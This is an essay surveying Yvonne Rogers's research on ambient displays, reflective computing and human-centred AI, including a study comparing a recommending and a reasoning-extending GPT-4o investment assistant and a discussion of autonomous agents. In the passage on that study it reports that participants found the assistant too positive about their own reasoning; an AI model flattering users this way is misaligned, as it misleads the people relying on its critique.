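Rogers tested a proposal of her own in a workplace study, *Ambient influence* (Rogers, Hazlewood and colleagues, 2010). The researchers installed displays, including twinkling lights set into the carpet, where people chose between the stairs and the lift. They ran the study "in the wild", meaning where people would ordinarily use the technology. They wanted to "push people towards a desired behavior" at the moment of choice, and to get people to reflect on what they and their colleagues did as a group.

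The method was surprising for a critic of calm computing, because ambient displays work at the edge of attention, like the plastic string at PARC. These lights, however, were meant to change people's behavior.

The two aims can also conflict. If a light in the carpet draws someone towards the stairs before they have thought about it, the display has influenced them without making them reflect. Researchers cannot tell from a count of people on the stairs who stopped to think and who just followed the lights, and people cannot report an influence they did not notice. Researchers therefore need both counts and people's own accounts. A rise in stair use among people who say that nothing has changed would count against the claim that the display made them think.

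Influence of that kind would be hard to reconcile with the 2006 paper. Rogers had defended persuasive devices because their users take an active part, which people cannot do if they have not noticed the influence. One could reply that the lights leave everyone free to take the lift, and that a display of the group's behaviour gives people something to think about afterwards. Many would also be glad of the exercise. These are reasons to consider the installation harmless or even beneficial, but only the display gives a reason to call it reflective.

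Akhtar (2026), in *Reflective Computing*, applies a stricter standard. Akhtar examined 134 interactive systems from 1996 to 2026, argued that computing lacks a tradition whose main aim is to help people reflect, and proposed one. A system belongs to it only if reflection is the system's primary aim, people control whether and when they reflect, they decide what their reflections mean, and the system does not covertly use what they reveal. Akhtar explicitly excludes systems that ask people to reflect in order to make them comply with a goal the designer chose.

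Twenty systems qualified, but the stairs installation did not. Akhtar judged that reflection was only a secondary aim of the installation and that the system, not the person, set the pace. On a separate scale of reflective qualities, the installation scored 7 out of 14, which tied for the highest score among 20 persuasive systems that averaged 3.8. WaterBot, the tap device Rogers used as an example in 2006, scored 2, partly because it exposed individual behaviour to others.

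Akhtar cites the stairs study but not Rogers's 2006 paper, a notable gap in an article about the lack of a tradition of reflection. Rogers had asked twenty years earlier for technology that provokes people to learn and reflect. Akhtar could fairly answer that Rogers never made reflection the single organising aim, since her programme also allowed for excitement, peer pressure and gentle nagging.

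The survey gives some support to Rogers's preference for having people take the initiative. Systems in which people set the pace averaged 5.7 for their other reflective qualities, compared with 3.8 for those in which the system set it. But this result depends on a difficult judgement. Before resolving their differences, Akhtar and a second coder agreed on who set the pace in only 62% of cases. The scores also describe the systems' designs, so they don't measure how much anyone reflected.

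Eleven of the 12 systems from 2021 onwards involved people working with AI. The survey included 12 such systems across all years. They averaged 3.9, barely above persuasive technology, and eight of them gave people answers or verdicts with no room for interpretation. Akhtar chose the systems as notable examples rather than at random, so the figures can't be generalized to all AI products.

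## Rogers on AI, from human-centred design to tools for thinking

Rogers's work on AI looks for alternatives to systems that only give people a verdict. Her 2020 conference contribution on people and AI, two years before ChatGPT appeared, was titled *The New Zeitgeist*, and she reused the phrase in a 2022 commentary, "Human-centred AI: the new zeitgeist". In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest quotes the commentary as saying that the goal is to improve people's abilities and experiences "rather than replacing them through automation".

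The commentary was probably one of several on an article by Hancock. According to the summary in *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions* (2021), Hancock expected machines to become truly independent agents and saw existential threats in that. Rogers also wrote of "the creeping creepiness of AI". She had recently co-written *Creepy Technology* (Wozniak, Karolus and colleagues, 2021), on what creepy technology is and how to measure it.

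Rogers had stated her preference for extending people's abilities in 2006, but it was now far more common. Stanford had opened an institute for human-centred AI in 2019, and the European Union had adopted similar language. IBM, whose self-starting television Rogers had criticised, now described human-centred AI as systems that "amplify and augment rather than displace human abilities". When both a company that sells automation and a critic of automation can endorse a principle, it no longer helps much in deciding what to build.

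Rogers's later texts on AI, all co-written, are more specific. None of the three discussed below, two from 2025 and one from 2026, cites the 2006 paper. They show that she has held a similar position for twenty years, but they don't prove that the 2006 paper influenced them.

### Tools for thought

In April 2025, 56 researchers and designers met in Yokohama to discuss how generative AI affects the way people think. Ten authors, including Rogers, summarised the results in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Glassman and colleagues, 2025). They wanted tools that protect people's thinking and tools that improve it.

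Protecting it means asking, as Rogers did in 2006, whether people who let computers plan and decide for them become worse at planning and deciding. By 2025 researchers had begun to study this. Bo and colleagues, for example, watched students debug machine-learning code with an AI assistant. Students who already understood the problem asked specific, planned questions and did better. Those who did not understand it asked the assistant open-ended questions, and its answers led them to try unproductive approaches. The study suggests that the people most likely to rely on AI may gain least from it, but it does not show that anyone's ability declined. Tankelevitch and colleagues call for long-term studies of whether prolonged use affects independent reasoning.

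They also include an argument that does not depend on people losing an ability. The psychologist Markus Langer holds that people need to keep acquiring and judging knowledge for their motivation and well-being. If he is right, someone could have good reason to keep doing a task that a machine does better, even if they would never forget how to do it.

The synthesis is more relaxed about delegation than the 2006 paper. It raises the questions of when "lazy" just means spending effort elsewhere, and whether reflection has to be difficult to be worthwhile. It also partly supplies a test that the 2006 paper lacked for which activities to leave to people. Khurana and Chilana propose automating the routine steps and guiding people through the rest when a task is unfamiliar, when it involves complex decisions or creativity, or when the person wants to learn. The test is only partial because a step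 that is routine for an expert may be what a beginner needs to practise.

One prototype at the workshop reflected Rogers's long-standing taste for technology that unsettles people. It deliberately amplified an AI model's fabrications and surrounded people with surreal, sometimes disturbing scenes to provoke new ideas. Another proposal let students choose how much to think by switching between "Tell me the answer" and "Ask me a question".

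### An assistant that comments on the user's reasons

Rogers and her colleague Leon Reicherts had already tried a chatbot that asked experienced stock investors reflective questions. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) reports that the investors then considered points they had neglected. But the chatbot's questions followed fixed rules and sometimes had little to do with what the investor was thinking. A language model offered a way round this because it can respond to what someone has written.

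In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang, Rogers and three colleagues (2025) compared two assistants built on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. They asked 21 people to invest for an imaginary client, a fairly cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio for about ten years. The participants chose among 31 exchange-traded funds, each of which holds shares in many companies. Eighteen participants had invested in such funds before.

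Each person made decisions at three points, dated August 2024, 2026 and 2028, and received $10,000 to invest each time. They built the first portfolio without AI, then revised it twice, once with each assistant, in random order. The researchers invented the later prices and market news so that nobody could rely on memory.

With RecommendAI, participants pressed a button and received a list of funds to add or drop. With ExtendAI, they first had to write down what they planned to trade and why. It then returned their text with comments in bold that pointed out risks, overlaps and other considerations. The researchers had instructed it to avoid recommending particular funds. One participant had planned to buy only one of two biotechnology funds, but learned from ExtendAI that the funds had different focuses, so holding both would spread the risk.

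| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the decision | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Felt confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Gained new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Would use such an assistant | 86% | 76% |
| Preferred it overall | 11 people | 10 people |

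Participants spent nearly all of the extra time with ExtendAI on writing, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Some found the writing annoying, and others thought it stopped them from investing impulsively. With RecommendAI, the assistant had suggested 45% of the trades participants made. With ExtendAI, 23% of trades differed from the plan the person had written beforehand.

Reicherts and colleagues conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better outcomes, but their measures of diversification are mixed. People added an average of 3.0 countries to their portfolios after using ExtendAI, compared with 2.3 after using RecommendAI, and they also spread their money more evenly across countries. They spread it slightly better across industries after using RecommendAI. These differences are small compared with the variation between participants; for the number of countries added, the standard deviations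 were 5.9 and 4.2.

The most striking result is that people felt surer of their decisions with RecommendAI but were less happy with them afterwards. The researchers suggest that participants had relied on it too much, or that they felt the decision was not really theirs and blamed the assistant when it went badly. Both explanations are plausible, but the assistants were designed to help with long-term diversification, and participants rated their satisfaction after seeing two years of invented returns. A sensible long-term portfolio could easily disappoint its owner in two years.

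The interviews show that neither design reliably produced the thinking its designers expected. One man said he had followed RecommendAI "without thinking too much about it", while another thought he had reflected more with RecommendAI than with ExtendAI. A third admitted searching ExtendAI's comments for sentences that confirmed his strategy. ExtendAI builds on the user's own reasoning, and some participants found it too positive about that reasoning, which the researchers attribute to GPT-4o's general behaviour.

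Among the 21 participants, the gap in confidence was four people and the gap in satisfaction was five. The researchers called the study exploratory and ran no significance tests. They recruited most participants through their own networks and mailing lists, and allowed only one exchange with each assistant, so nobody could ask ExtendAI a follow-up question or challenge RecommendAI's choices. Newer models may give better recommendations and criticism, but the study cannot show which would improve more.

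The experiment also doesn't test Rogers's worry about dependence, because the only round without AI came before anyone had used either assistant. To find out whether RecommendAI weakened people's judgement, the researchers would have needed to take it away, preferably after months of use, and see how well people invested alone.

ExtendAI offers a way round the problem of Bob and his to-do list. One participant complained that RecommendAI "doesn't know my current state of mind", and the same was true of any computer that tried to guess why Bob had picked up his list. ExtendAI had less need to guess, because people told it what they intended and why. This took them eight minutes of writing, and some struggled to put their strategy into words at all.

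Recommendations and support for people's own reasoning can also work together. Zhang and Reicherts describe a study of airline pilots choosing where to land when they could not continue to their destination. One design continuously marked possible problems at nearby airports and left the choice to the pilot. Pilots accepted this design more readily than one that recommended an airport, and it led to less overreliance. Only combining the two made their decisions faster, because the marked problems had already prepared them to judge the recommendation.

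### When AI does the researchers' work

Rogers, Churchill and colleagues (2026) took up the question of what to hand over to AI in their own field, human-computer interaction (HCI). *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?* proposed a panel discussion for CHI, the field's main conference. They wrote that researchers had set out to make AI more human-centred, but that "the tables were turned" after generative AI arrived in late 2022. AI could now search the literature, write code, invent data, analyse interviews and even write an impressive conference paper.

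Their examples include an open letter, signed by more than 400 researchers, against using generative AI for reflexive thematic analysis, a method in which researchers interpret patterns in interviews and similar material. The signatories argued that this kind of interpretation is a human practice. Susanne Friese replied that nobody had to choose between a human analyst and a machine, and that rejecting AI because it cannot make meaning is like rejecting highlighters because they "cannot interpret a text". Her comparison works for software that finds and sorts passages, but it is less convincing for software that proposes the themes, because a highlighter doesn't suggest what to highlight.

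Another example is Synthetic Users, a company that offers designers interviews with "human-like AI participants" in place of real people. Rogers's feasibility argument, which is central to the 2006 paper, drew on the two days a researcher had spent following Bob. Designers would not need such visits if simulated users could stand in for people, but a simulated Bob could not have revealed that the real one wanted to reread Marsha's card before he looked for her number, unless the model already had some reason to predict it.

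Rogers and colleagues report similar objections to AI-written personas, the imaginary users whom designers keep in mind. Nobody knows how well such personas represent real people, and some real users may be overlooked. They add that these concerns do not arise when humans write the personas. This is too generous, because a designer can also invent a convenient and unrepresentative user.

Rogers and her co-authors wrote the paper to invite debate, so they mostly ask questions. They ask whether researchers should embrace these changes or resist them, and what would be good or dangerous about a world in which AI takes over work once done by "hand and head". In 2006 Rogers was confident that ambitious attempts to automate everyday life were failing. Twenty years later, she and her co-authors call AI's new abilities remarkable and the future "exciting but worrying", and they no longer treat AI's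 incompetence as the main reason to keep people involved.

### The people behind the machine

The panel paper also mentions that many people paid to answer online surveys, on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, now use AI to write their answers. Guest is interested in the opposite deception, in which human work passes for a machine's. Amazon's site is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a person hidden inside.

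Guest defines AI very broadly, as any relationship in which a technology appears to do some of people's cognitive labour. This definition can include an abacus, or an alarm clock, which replaced the "knocker-upper" paid to wake workers. All AI is then human-centred, whether or not its makers intend it, because people design it, supply its data, operate it and correct it. Calling only some AI "human-centred" can hide how much the rest depends on human work. Guest points in particular to badly paid workers in the Global South who help produce and refine chatbots' output.

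Guest sets the label aside and asks what a technology does to the people involved. It may enhance their abilities, replace their labour without harm, or displace it in a way that makes them lose skills and hides who is doing the work. The same object can affect people differently. A calculator displaces the numeracy of a child who has not yet learned to add, but does no such harm to an adult who has. This answers the calculator question better than Rogers did, because it takes into account what the person has already learned.

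Guest draws fewer distinctions within recent AI, classing language models used for essays, image generators and chatbots used for company as displacement and as harmful. ExtendAI doesn't fit that verdict easily, because its users had to write out their own reasoning before they got any help. But both assistants relied equally on whatever hidden labour went into GPT-4o. A tool can therefore be good for its user's thinking and still depend on exploiting other people.

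Rogers says little about those other people in her arguments. She used the comparison with Victorian servants to discuss how being waited on affects the employer, whereas Guest objects that people are still working as servants.

### Agents that act for people

While Rogers and her colleagues were designing assistants that leave the work to people, companies moved towards the machines she had argued against. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) described a shift to agents that operate with little human intervention, such as one that compares prices, chooses items and completes the purchase. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its Dots agents, which compete with Meta's Muse, to subscribers paying $20 a month (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*). Dots can browse, email and buy on their own initiative through accounts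 their users connect.

These products weaken the feasibility argument. Rogers had expected systems that act for people to succeed only in highly constrained settings, but these products operate on the open web. They can do so partly because people can now tell a machine what they want in ordinary language, so it doesn't have to make the inferences she thought so difficult. An agent with access to someone's messages and calls also has records that earlier systems lacked. Those records might have shown that Bob had already telephoned Marsha. The agent can also ask when it is unsure, as Sal's alarm clock did.

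But an agent that buys a train ticket on request is carrying out a wish, and anticipating one is harder. In a 2026 survey that treats proactive computing as a realistic aim, Lee separates predicting what someone will need from deciding whether to act on the prediction. Prediction has improved. One team trained a system to recognise activities from 700,000 person-days of data from wearable devices. But such systems still have trouble with new people and new devices, and the fact that someone is sitting down cannot be used to tell whether they are stressed, busy or about to do something else. Lee also expects brain sensors to detect some intentions before people act on them, though they could not detect what Bob meant to do with his notebook if he had not yet decided.

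So the feasibility argument still holds mainly for wishes that people have not formed or expressed. This is a much narrower claim than the one Rogers made in 2006, and it gives designers little reason to keep agents away from tasks that people can describe.

Researchers still lack good ways to judge systems that take the initiative. In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain that the word "proactive" covers everything from simple reminders to systems that pursue a person's goals. They add that standard usability questionnaires were validated on systems that wait for a command, and don't measure whether an unrequested action was well timed or welcome. People usually want to keep control at first and accept more initiative as they get used to a system. This may be a reasonable response to a machine that has proved itself, or it may be the start of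 the dependence Rogers feared.

Delegating to an AI need not be lazy, and the case for it gets stronger as agents improve. Participants took half as long with RecommendAI as with ExtendAI, and about half of them preferred it. Someone who doesn't want to become a better investor could reasonably spend the nine minutes saved on something they care about, as Nilsson and colleagues argued about household chores.

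Some of the evidence against delegation will also matter less as agents improve. Zhang and Reicherts found that people relied too heavily on AI recommendations when decisions were difficult, and that this overreliance grew over repeated sessions, even short ones. But overreliance here means accepting wrong advice, so it does little damage if the advice is nearly always right. Such findings concern the risks of fallible machines, which makes them more relevant to Rogers's first argument than to her second.

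Rogers's second argument assumed that the machine works. To assess it, researchers need to know whether people who delegate successfully for years lose abilities they later need, and whether they miss the activity itself. Supervision is the most practical case. Tankelevitch and colleagues ask how people will keep the expertise to check an agent's work once their own role has shrunk to setting goals, limits and tests, a question much like one Tennenhouse left open in 2000. More reliable agents could make supervision harder, because supervisors would get less practice at catching mistakes.
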